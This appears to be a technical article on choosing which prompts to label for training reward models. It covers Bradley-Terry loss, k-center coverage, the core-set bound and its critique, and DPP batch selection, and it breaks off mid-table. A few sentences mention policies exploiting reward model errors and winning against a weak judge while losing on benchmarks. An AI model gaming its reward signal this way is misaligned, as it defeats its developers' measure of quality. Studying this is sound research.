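# Choosing which prompts to label for reward models: diversity, uncertainty or random sampling

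## Reward models and the choice of prompts to label

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use these scores to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. The reward model learns from labels, which are made when someone compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Labels cost money and the supply of possible prompts is practically endless, so a developer has to decide which prompts to label. Researchers disagree about how to choose them, and about whether any deliberate choice beats drawing prompts at random.

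### Learning a score from comparisons

The training recipe took its familiar three-step form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developers first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations. Labellers then ranked several of its outputs, and the developers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

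Each training example for the reward model consists of a prompt $x$, the response the labeller preferred, $y_w$, and the response the labeller rejected, $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The user prefers the second answer. The label records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or why.

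To get from such verdicts to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training looks for the network whose scores make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all labels:

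$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\big)$$

If the network scores the winner 3 points above the loser, the pair adds about 0.05 to the total loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a pair with the loser 3 points ahead adds 3.05. Training therefore adjusts the network mostly in response to pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The earlier layers turn the prompt and response into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The final layer takes a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, fitting the weights $\eta$ is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so only the differences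 between scores are meaningful. Any part of the features that depends on the prompt alone also cancels in the subtraction. The prompt still matters because it determines what counts as a good answer, but it affects the predictions through the responses, which makes it somewhat harder to choose prompts by looking at the prompts alone.

The formula also assumes that all labellers share the same reward scale. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so some of the noise in the labels comes from pooling labels from different people.

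*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for a trained reward model, including reinforcement learning, data filtering and choosing among candidate responses when the language model is in use. Reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the language model (the "policy") to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy may find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method in which the language model generates N responses and the one with the highest reward model score is used.

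Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but computes the reward from how much more probable a response is under the policy than under a fixed reference model. Many experiments on choosing what to label use DPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Pool, selection, labelling, retraining

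In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items to label. It starts with a pool of unlabelled prompts, with or without candidate responses, and a budget of labels. A selection rule picks some items, annotators label them, the model trains on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran this loop on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. In each round they drew 500 prompts at random, each with ten responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so the prompts gave 22,500 possible comparisons, of which they randomly kept 20,000 as candidates for the selection rule. An existing reward model supplied the labels instead of human annotators, a common way to save money in this literature. After each round they retrained their own reward model and tested it.

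Selection normally happens in batches, because annotators work in parallel and retraining a large network after every label would be impractical. Shen, Sun and Ton tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. The rule they favoured did better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. But retraining was unusually fast for them because their reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, which needed only a few minutes to learn from 10,000 labels. At the other extreme, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, picked a fifth of all the comparisons in their pool as one batch, before seeing any labels.

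When prompts are labeled in batches, the model learns nothing from a batch until it is complete. Suppose the pool holds fifty rewordings of one tax question that is hard for the current model. A rule that scores each prompt separately gives all fifty a high score, so the batch may include all of them even though their labels would teach the model nearly the same thing. Much of the interest in diversity comes from this problem.

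Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a version of the loop to train leading open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered about a million preference pairs over eight rounds before scaling up automatically. In each round, they tested the current reward model on pairs that humans had checked, then retrieved similar pairs from the pool. They retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer for each pair it got right (four if it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6, one at 0.9). Other language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by human-labelled examples. Human labelling was slow because annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have code executed before judging it, so it still matters which pairs humans label.

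### Which prompts, which responses, how many comparisons

A labelling plan specifies which prompts to use, which two responses the annotator will compare, and how many comparisons each prompt gets. Studies often change two or three of these choices at once and credit the gain to "active learning" in general.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes how Qwen's developers chose which prompts to label for reward modeling. They sorted user prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled across the tags to balance diversity and complexity.

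Other work takes the prompts as given and chooses which responses to compare, so it doesn't address which prompts to label. Its recommendations can conflict. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and match or beat fixed methods of building a dataset with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead proposes near-ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative.

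The two responses in a comparison don't have to answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports an experiment with 40,000 comparisons in which reward models were better when each comparison paired responses to different prompts. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar. A reward model labelled the comparisons, so it is unclear whether people could reliably judge between responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof.

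With a fixed labelling budget, collecting more comparisons per prompt means covering fewer prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) held the number of annotated responses fixed and compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. In one series with a small language model, the average reward of the trained model's outputs rose from 53.8 to 54.7 to 55.3 as the number of prompts fell. The number of ranked pairs also rose, from 24,000 to 48,000 to 72,000, because two ranked responses contain one pair, three contain three and four contain six. The result therefore doesn't show that using fewer prompts is better when the budget is counted in pairwise judgements. The study also trained language models, not reward models.

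A developer can also buy several labels for the same item to average out the noise. *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a study of ordinary classification, notes that 12,000 annotations can label 12,000 examples once, or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied annotation, prompt selection and response pairs separately because, they argue, earlier work conflated them. Better annotation raised their average benchmark score by 1.78 points, better prompt selection by 1.07 and better response pairs by 2.46. Prompt selection gave the smallest gain, but this result comes from one selection rule with DPO training. The rule kept prompts for which answers from different language models received similar scores, so using it required generating and scoring answers first.

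Other methods combine the choice of prompts and the choice of response pairs by design. The active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, then keeps the response pairs with the widest reward margin. A result for the whole procedure cannot show which step was responsible. Shen, Sun and Ton's loop has a less obvious version of this problem. They drew prompts at random and used their rule to select only comparisons, but a batch of 125 comparisons cannot cover all 500 prompts, so the rule also determined which prompts were used and how often.

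### Covering a space of prompts

An embedding is a vector that a language model uses to represent a text. Texts with similar content tend to have nearby vectors, so the distance between embeddings can serve as a distance between prompts. A set of labelled prompts covers the pool well if every prompt in the pool is close to a labelled one. The covering radius is the largest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest labelled prompt, so a smaller radius means better coverage.

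This definition covers only the pool, so if the pool has no medical questions, the covering radius can be tiny even though medicine is left out. Researchers also use "coverage" more loosely, for a batch whose items differ from one another or whose vectors point in many directions. All these versions assume that what the reward model learns from one prompt carries over to its neighbours.

### What "generalizes better" can mean

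The most direct test of a reward model is how often it ranks the preferred response first on held-out comparisons. Held-out likelihood is a stricter test because it also penalizes misplaced confidence. When the test prompts come from the same source as the training pool, both measures mostly reflect performance on common prompts. If broad coverage helps, the benefit should appear on an out-of-distribution test, which takes its prompts from a different source.

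Other measures assess the reward model in use. Best-of-N reward is the true quality, or a trusted proxy for it, of the responses the model picks. Another measure is the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. These measures do not always agree with accuracy. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, which draws mostly on previously unused human prompts, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and performance in best-of-16 selection. The relationship was much weaker with PPO. Across 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the training set-up. Results fell sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

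Building a test set also involves choosing between more prompts and more responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, at a fixed annotation budget, more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, though the gains shrank quickly. It found no significant difference for PPO.

The policy's win rate alone can be a misleading measure of a selection rule, because the rule may have helped the policy exploit the judge's errors. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, some won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model but lost over ten points on standard benchmarks.

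### Four positions and a small example

The positions on which prompts to label are easy to state:

- **Cover.** Spread the labels so that no part of the pool lies far from a labelled prompt, because a reward model is least trustworthy far from its training data.
- **Seek uncertainty.** Label what the current model is least sure about, because a verdict it could already predict teaches it little.
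- **Combine the two.** Look for uncertain items that also differ from one another, because uncertainty alone can fill a batch with near-copies.
- **Sample at random.** Draw uniformly from the pool, because this already brings in much of its variety at almost no cost.

The comparison methods in Ding and colleagues include random sampling, two measures of uncertainty, and a method that combines disagreement between models with prompt diversity. None of them selects prompts for coverage alone.

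The differences are easier to see in a toy pool of 100 prompts whose embeddings have only two dimensions. Sixty are everyday questions, all at the point A = (1, 0). Thirty-nine are coding questions, all at B = (0, 1). The last is an odd prompt at C = (4, 4). A and B are about 1.4 apart, while C is exactly 5 from each of them. We can't tell from its position alone whether the odd prompt is garbage that someone pasted by accident or a sensible request of a kind that few users make.

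Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and real prompts rarely share a point. The toy pool also leaves out responses, which is a larger simplification. Reward models use features of the response as well as the prompt, so two coding questions at the same point could still give an annotator very different comparisons to judge.

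## Covering the pool: k-center selection and its guarantee

The most literal way to spread labels across a pool is to choose the prompts that make the covering radius as small as the budget allows. This is the k-center problem. The textbook version asks where to build $k$ fire stations so that the house farthest from any station is as close to one as possible. With prompt embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as the houses and $k$ labels as the stations, the goal is to find the set $S$ of $k$ prompts that minimizes

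$$\delta(S)=\max_{i}\,\min_{j\in S}\, d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\delta(S)$ is the covering radius, which depends only on the worst-served prompt in the pool.

The formula uses no labels or predictions, so a developer can choose an entire batch before paying for annotation and doesn't have to trust a half-trained reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Near-copies also stop being a problem, because once one of the fifty rewordings of the tax question has a label, choosing a second would barely change the radius. A developer who plans to optimize a policy against the reward model has some reason to worry more about the worst-covered prompts than the typical ones, because reinforcement learning can push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

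### Farthest-first selection

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so people use a greedy shortcut called farthest-first traversal:

1. Start with the prompts that already have labels. If there are none, start with any prompt.
2. Measure the distance from every other prompt to its nearest chosen prompt.
3. Add the prompt with the largest such distance.
4. Update the distances and repeat until the budget runs out.

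The resulting radius is never more than twice the best possible one. Suppose the algorithm starts with no prompts selected, picks $k$ prompts and ends with radius $\delta$. Some prompt then lies at distance $\delta$ from its nearest pick. The picks are also at least $\delta$ apart, because each new pick was the prompt farthest from the earlier ones, and that farthest distance never increases as picks are added. Together, these $k+1$ prompts are all at least $\delta$ apart. An optimal set has only $k$ centers, so two of these prompts must share a center. By the triangle inequality, those two are at most twice the optimal radius apart, so $\delta$ is at most twice the optimal radius.

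The argument relies on the triangle inequality, which Euclidean distance satisfies but one minus the cosine similarity, a popular choice for text, does not. Scaling every embedding to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance picks the same prompts as one minus the cosine similarity and restores the guarantee.

Suppose the budget covers two labels in the toy pool, which has everyday questions at A, coding questions at B and one odd prompt at C. Starting from A, the algorithm adds C, which is farther away than B. The radius is then 1.41, the distance from B to A. Starting from B gives B and C, and starting from C gives C plus either A or B. All of these sets are optimal, since any pair without C has a radius of 5. So k-center always uses one of the two labels on the odd prompt and leaves either the 39 coding questions or the 60 everyday questions without a labelled prompt of their own kind.

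### The core-set theorem

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave this rule its theoretical justification. They wanted a core-set, a small subset that works nearly as well for training as the whole pool. They split the trained model's expected loss into three parts: the difference between its loss on the pool and its loss on new data, its loss on the labelled items, and the difference between its average loss on the pool and on the labelled items. They argued that the first two are usually small for large image networks, so the selection rule should aim to reduce the third.

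Their theorem concerns classification into $M$ classes. Write $\ell(x,c)$ for the model's loss on input $x$ when the true class is $c$, and $p_c(x)$ for the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$. The assumptions are:

- The $n$ pool items and their classes are independent draws from one distribution.
- For any fixed class, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $\lambda d$. The loss lies between 0 and $L$.
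- Moving the input by $d$ changes each class probability by at most $\mu d$.
- Every pool item lies within $\delta$ of a labelled item.
- The trained model has zero loss on every labelled item.

Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,c_i)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\ell(x_j,c_j)\right|\;\le\;\delta\,(\lambda+\mu L M)+L\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

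The square-root term shrinks quickly as the pool grows. For 50,000 items, with $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, it is about 0.005. The selection rule can only affect the covering radius $\delta$. The number of labels doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so, as Sener and Savarese point out, an extra label improves the bound only if it reduces $\delta$.

The proof compares each pool item $x_i$ with its nearest labelled item $x_j$, at distance $d_i$. The expected loss at $x_i$ is $\sum_c p_c(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,c)$. The proof first replaces the class probabilities at $x_i$ with those at $x_j$. Each of the $M$ probabilities changes by at most $\mu d_i$ and multiplies a loss of at most $L$, so this step adds at most $\mu L M d_i$ to the bound. Replacing the losses at $x_i$ with those at $x_j$ adds at most $\lambda d_i$. The remaining term is the expected loss at the labelled item, which the proof sets to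 zero. The proof then replaces every $d_i$ with the largest one, $\delta$, and averages over the pool. The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation.

Sener and Savarese tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. They measured distances between images in the network's last fully connected layer, retrained the network from scratch after each round, and averaged over five random starting sets. The rule beat random sampling, several uncertainty rules and a clustering rule on all three datasets. The margin was largest when the network could also learn from the unlabelled images. They attributed this to better features, which made the distances more meaningful. The margin was smallest on CIFAR-100,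 as one would expect from the factor $M$ in the bound.

The paper also tested a rule that used the hidden labels to favour images on which the current network had the highest loss. Random sampling still beat it. A plot showed that the rule's chosen images were bunched together and left out large parts of the data, so knowing exactly where the model fails was not enough when the failures resembled one another.

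They also refined the greedy answer with an integer program that is allowed to leave a few outliers uncovered. Selecting 5,000 of 50,000 images this way took about six minutes in total and improved accuracy slightly. The plain greedy version took two seconds once the distances were computed, and it still beat the other methods.

### How much the guarantee guarantees

The image results made k-center a standard method, although later studies often failed to reproduce its advantage over random sampling. In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) re-examined the proof to see how well it supports the method.

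The first problem is that the proof sets the expected loss at a labelled item to zero. This requires zero loss for every class the item could have received, a condition called zero conditional risk, but zero training loss only means zero loss on the class the annotator reported. The two conditions are the same if each image has one correct class, but not if the same input can receive different labels.

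In Equilbey's counterexample, every item in a pool belongs to one of two classes with probability one half, regardless of its position. One item gets a label, and the model learns to predict that item's class everywhere. Training loss is zero, and neither the loss nor the class probabilities vary with position, so $\lambda=\mu=0$ and the radius term in the bound is zero. For a pool of 10,000 items, the theorem as originally stated would bound the gap at 0.012 with 95% confidence, but the true gap is about 0.5.

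The second problem is the size of the bound. The loss never exceeds $L$, so a bound above $L$ is uninformative. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two pool items of different classes, and suppose every item has one correct class. A class probability then falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of $\Delta$, so $\mu$ is at least $1/\Delta$. For the bound to drop below $L$, the radius must be smaller than $\Delta/M$. But at any radius below $\Delta$, each pool item has the same class as its nearest labelled neighbour. The bound is therefore informative only when copying that neighbour's label would already classify the entire pool correctly.

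In a pool of 1,297 scanned digits, $\Delta$ was 1.22, so the radius had to fall below 0.12. The two closest images were 0.33 apart, so that required labelling every image. Greedy k-center had to select 54% of the digits just to get the radius below $\Delta$. In a pool of 2,000 images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, it had to select between 88% and 93%, depending on how Equilbey measured distance.

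The factor $M$ matters less for preference labels, which have only two classes. Equilbey also shows that the same proof works with half the factor, which removes it when there are two classes. The radius would still have to be smaller than the distance between the two closest comparisons with opposite labels.

The proof also doesn't use k-center, so the inequality holds for a random sample too, with that sample's radius in place of $\delta$. Recommending k-center requires experiments showing that sets with a smaller radius tend to produce better models.

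### Covering on average

The radius enters the proof only in the last step, which replaces every distance with the largest one. Without that step, the bound depends on the mean distance from the prompts in the pool to their nearest labelled prompts. Minimizing this mean changes the choice in the toy pool to A and B, which give a mean of 0.05 because 99 prompts are at distance zero and one is at distance 5. The mean is 0.55 for A and C, and 0.85 for B and C.

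K-medoids minimizes mean distance. Its greedy form adds the item that most reduces the mean, so in the toy pool it picks A, then B. It ignores the odd prompt, C, which is sensible if C is garbage but a problem if C is a request the reward model will have to judge later.

Equilbey's version of the proof also shows what the mean distance leaves out. Assign each pool item to its nearest labelled item, so that the pool splits into cells. A cell is pure if everything in it belongs to the same class as the labelled item. Where the classes match, the losses at the two items differ by at most $\lambda d_i$. Where they don't, the losses can differ by as much as $L$. Averaging over the pool gives

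$$\left|\text{pool loss}-\text{cell-weighted labelled loss}\right|\;\le\;\lambda\,\bar d_{\text{pure}}+L\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of pool items whose class differs from that of their labelled neighbour, and $\bar d_{\text{pure}}$ is the sum of the other items' distances divided by $n$. The weighted loss counts each labelled item once for every pool item in its cell. This version does not assume zero loss or smooth class probabilities, but computing $\tau$ requires labelling the pool. The bound is also still very loose. With k-center on raw MNIST pixels, the right-hand side was 3.97, while the actual difference was 0.32 and could not have exceeded 1.

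The experiments are more useful than the bounds. Equilbey compared k-center, greedy k-medoids and random sampling, starting from 20 random labels and adding 8 to 128 more, with 50 repetitions. It trained a logistic regression on fixed features, using the digits, MNIST and an artificial pool of 600 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, on which even the best possible classifier has a 15% error rate.

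k-center achieved the smallest radius everywhere, as it should. On MNIST, though, its mean distance was worse than that of random sampling, because it spent labels on isolated images and left the crowded regions farther from any label. It was also less accurate than random sampling with all four distances that Equilbey computed without using class labels. On the digits it did better, cutting the error rate by 1.3 percentage points relative to random sampling with 128 added labels. k-medoids cut it by 3.1 points, and it beat random sampling on both image pools under every distance. On the Gaussian pool, the three rules produced nearly the same error.

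The choice of distance caused part of the trouble. When Equilbey retrained a small neural network after each batch and measured distances in its hidden layer, k-center overtook random sampling on MNIST at every budget, and its advantage on the digits grew to 2.5 points. This fits Sener and Savarese's remark about features. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) also links k-center's success to the quality of the embedding, and adds that even spacing may not match the boundaries the model has to learn.

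The two studies had different results with clustering, however. Sener and Savarese found that labelling cluster centers worked poorly, and suggested that the first random labels already covered those areas. Equilbey's k-medoids takes existing labels into account, so it is less likely to select points there again. Equilbey also used at most 148 labels, while Sener and Savarese used thousands. It seems plausible that crowded regions are still worth labelling when there are few labels, and that the fringes become more useful later. Newer rules such as ProbCover and MaxHerding also try to cover as much of the pool's mass as possible instead of selecting its most distant point.

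### When annotators disagree

The assumption of zero conditional risk fails for preferences, though it may be tolerable for photographs of cats and trucks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is one point higher still loses 27% of the time. Even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of 0.58 on that comparison, not far below the 0.69 for two equally rewarded responses.

The proof can be adapted, but the result is weaker. The expected loss at the nearest labelled item can no longer be set to zero, so it remains in the result as an extra term averaged over the pool. The loss must also be bounded, which means capping the reward differences. Reducing the covering radius does not change the extra term. A model that fits every label perfectly, as the theorem assumes, makes this term larger because it fits minority verdicts as if they were correct.

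When verdicts are noisy, a label can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the radius. Suppose one comparison represents a whole region of similar ones, and 73% of people would choose its first response. A single label favours the wrong response 27% of the time, and the reward model may apply that mistake to the whole region. Taking the majority of three independent labels lowers the error rate to 18%, even though two of those labels leave the radius unchanged. Labelling near-copies can help in the same way, but k-center avoids them by design. Equilbey's Gaussian pool is the closest of the three to this situation, and neither kind of coverage gained much over random sampling there.

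Real annotators may be less reliable than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because their inconsistency isn't always random noise around a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found inconsistencies that were systematically skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels from the same people would not average out this kind of error.

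Experiments that use a reward model as the annotator can hide all this. If the model always picks the higher-scoring response, the same comparison gets the same label every time, and the zero-risk assumption is much more reasonable than with human annotators.

The smoothness assumption is also hard to justify when distance is measured between prompts alone. Swapping the order of the two responses reverses the preference label without changing the prompt, and two neighbouring prompts can have response pairs with opposite labels. The theorem applies only if distance is measured between whole comparisons, including the responses. It doesn't support covering prompts alone, though that may still be a good heuristic.

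### k-center on preference data

There is very little direct evidence on how k-center performs with preference labels. The literature looks larger than it is because papers also use the term "core-set" for other methods. Shen and colleagues tested a core-set baseline built for logistic regression, which is a different method from k-center. *AMPO* (2025) uses the term for clustering the candidate responses to a prompt. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) runs k-center on prompt embeddings, but as a baseline for choosing instruction-tuning examples, where the model learns from written answers.

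*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer test, in which simulated robots learned from preferences between short clips of their movements. On a four-legged walking task, greedy k-center chose which pairs of clips to show a simulated teacher. Over ten runs, k-center did no better than uniform random sampling and took longer to compute, while uncertainty sampling beat both. The clips came from the robot's own recent behaviour, so the pool kept changing as the robot learned, unlike a fixed pool of user prompts.

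Another line of robot research gives some support to selecting extreme comparisons. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a procedure that first keeps the 200 most informative comparisons and then chooses a varied batch of ten from them. One version labels the medoid of each cluster, while another clusters only the comparisons on the outer boundary of the set. In simulations for *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the boundary version performed best in every environment, the opposite of what Equilbey's image pools would suggest. However, the candidates had already been filtered for informativeness, so an extreme comparison was less likely to be useless.

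Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of k-center selection for language models in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. They then chose a small number of these responses for GPT to score from 0 to 5, either at random or with greedy k-center, measuring distance on the prompts alone or on the prompts and responses together. They trained an evaluator on GPT's scores, used it to score the remaining responses, and trained with DPO on the responses it rated best and worst for each prompt.

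Coverage had its most favourable results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, run with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the change in the language model's score in percentage points, with the spread across nine training runs in brackets.

| Labels bought | Random | k-center on prompts | k-center on prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.83 (0.39) | −0.90 (0.62) | −0.04 (0.36) |
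| 1,200 | +0.62 (0.56) | +0.79 (0.46) | +1.02 (0.77) |
| 1,700 | +1.00 (0.25) | +1.26 (0.55) | +1.38 (0.26) |
| 4,800 | +1.20 (0.60) | +1.54 (0.14) | +1.54 (0.51) |

Covering the prompts alone gained at most 0.34 points over random sampling, which is hard to distinguish from noise with spreads this large. Covering the responses as well looks better at 400 labels, where it avoided most of the damage. But random sampling beat both versions at 1,200 and 4,800 labels on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the model's answers with those of a reference model and is closer to the intended use of a preference-trained evaluator. The advantage on MMLU also depended on the starting model. K-center did about as well as random sampling or worse with the weakest of the three models that Chen and colleagues trained.

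Chen and colleagues also measured the evaluator's loss on held-out scores, which is the result most relevant to reward models. They expected k-center selection to lower this loss by improving what the evaluator learns, but the losses showed no consistent ordering between k-center and random sampling. They suggest that the gains came from something subtler than a better evaluator overall. With differences this small, chance is an equally good explanation.

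## Batches of dissimilar items: determinantal point processes

K-center uses only the prompts' positions, so it can't favour a prompt whose label would improve the reward model more than its neighbours' labels would. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets of the pool that makes sets of dissimilar items more likely, and it can also include a score for how useful each item is.

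### Why the best items make a poor batch

If a developer sends annotators the ten comparisons with the highest scores for informativeness, near-copies may fill the batch, as with the fifty rewordings of the tax question. The developer wants to maximize the information in all ten verdicts together, but checking every possible batch is impractical because 10 comparisons can be chosen from 200 in about 22 quadrillion ways. A DPP replaces the joint information with a determinant, which requires only a score for each item and a similarity for each pair.

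### How a determinant penalizes similarity

A DPP is defined by a kernel matrix $L$ with one row and one column for each item in the pool. The entry $L_{ij}$ measures how similar items $i$ and $j$ are, and the diagonal entry $L_{ii}$ measures how desirable item $i$ is on its own. The matrix must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which is always true if its entries are inner products of feature vectors. Write $L_S$ for the part of the matrix that involves only the items in $S$. The DPP then draws $S$ with probability

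$$P(S)=\frac{\det(L_S)}{\sum_{S'}\det(L_{S'})}$$

For two items, the determinant is

$$\det(L_{\{i,j\}})=L_{ii}L_{jj}-L_{ij}^2$$

If both diagonal entries are 1, the determinant for two items with a similarity of 0 is 1. It falls to 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.19 at 0.9. For identical items it is zero, so a DPP never draws them together.

In larger sets, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the items' feature vectors span. It is close to zero whenever one vector is close to a combination of the others, even if no two vectors are alike. This makes the determinant stricter than the average distance between items. Four prompts that form two tight pairs far apart have a large average distance, but their determinant is close to zero. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, saw this difference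 when they trained language models to vary their answers and asked each one 100 times to recommend a city to visit. The model trained to increase average distance mostly recommended two major cities, while the one trained on the determinant gave the most varied recommendations.

An ordinary DPP draws sets of varying size. Developers with a fixed budget use a k-DPP, which applies the same formula but allows only sets of $k$ items.

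The simplest kernel is the linear one, $L_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j$, but it limits the size of the batch. In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ vectors are linearly dependent and have a determinant of zero. Embeddings with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't produce a batch of more than 4,096 items. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, wanted to select 10,000 examples, so they used a Gaussian kernel instead:

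$$S_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With this kernel, the kernel matrix of any set of distinct items has a positive determinant, however many items the set contains. The width $\sigma$ controls how far apart two items must be before their similarity is close to zero.

### Adding a quality score

To include a quality score $q_i$ for each item, set $L_{ij}=q_iS_{ij}q_j$. The determinant then splits into two factors:

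$$\det(L_S)=\Big(\prod_{i\in S}q_i^2\Big)\det(S_S)$$

Here $S_S$ is the similarity matrix for the chosen items. Suppose the batch already contains an item of quality 1. Adding a near-copy with the same quality and a similarity of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19. Adding an unrelated item with half the quality gives 0.25, so the DPP assigns a higher probability to the batch with the unrelated item. If that item's quality were only 0.4, the determinant would be 0.16, and the batch with the near-copy would be more probable.

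Raising the scores to a power $\gamma$ changes the balance between score and diversity. With $\gamma=0$ only diversity counts, while a large $\gamma$ makes the batch close to a list of the top-scoring items. Trying several values of $\gamma$ on real labels would use up the labeling budget, so Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, tuned it on invented labels instead. For classification, they picked random items as class centers and assigned every other item to the class of its nearest center. Performance did not depend much on the exact value of $\gamma$.

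### Drawing a set or taking the most probable one

A developer can draw a random set from the DPP or look for the most probable set, called the mode, which is the set with the largest determinant. The two can differ a lot because the number of similar prompts in the pool affects a random draw but not the mode. In a random draw, a common type of prompt has many chances to appear, since each copy counts separately.

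Exact sampling is expensive because it requires decomposing the whole kernel matrix, which has 10 billion entries for a pool of 100,000 prompts. A cheaper method starts with some batch and repeatedly swaps one item for another, favouring swaps that lead to larger determinants. In practice, most people approximate the mode with a greedy algorithm:

1. Choose the item with the largest diagonal entry.
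2. For each remaining item, calculate the factor by which adding it would multiply the determinant.
3. Add the item with the largest factor, and repeat until the batch is full.

If $\ell_i$ lists the similarities between item $i$ and the items already in $S$, the factor is

$$L_{ii}-\ell_i^\top L_S^{-1}\ell_i$$

This is the squared distance from item $i$'s feature vector to the span of the chosen vectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The algorithm therefore resembles the farthest-first traversal used for k-center, but it measures distance to this span instead of to the nearest chosen item. It takes time roughly proportional to $nk^2$ to choose $k$ items from a pool of $n$.

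The greedy algorithm has a much weaker guarantee here than for k-center. Even approximating the mode is NP-hard, and the unavoidable error factor grows exponentially with batch size. Bıyık and colleagues developed a slower algorithm that, for a batch of $k$ items, comes within a factor of $e^k$ of the largest determinant. For a batch of ten, that factor is about 22,000. In tests on random points in a square, the slower algorithm did at least as well as the greedy one in 93% of runs with three points and 97% with twenty. They still used the greedy algorithm in their main experiments because it was considerably faster.

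### Two labels in the toy pool

The toy pool contains 60 everyday questions at A = (1, 0), 39 coding questions at B = (0, 1) and one odd prompt at C = (4, 4). With a linear kernel and a budget of two labels, any pair from the same point has a determinant of zero. The other pairs have these weights:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Determinant, raw vectors | Total weight | Determinant, unit length | Total weight |
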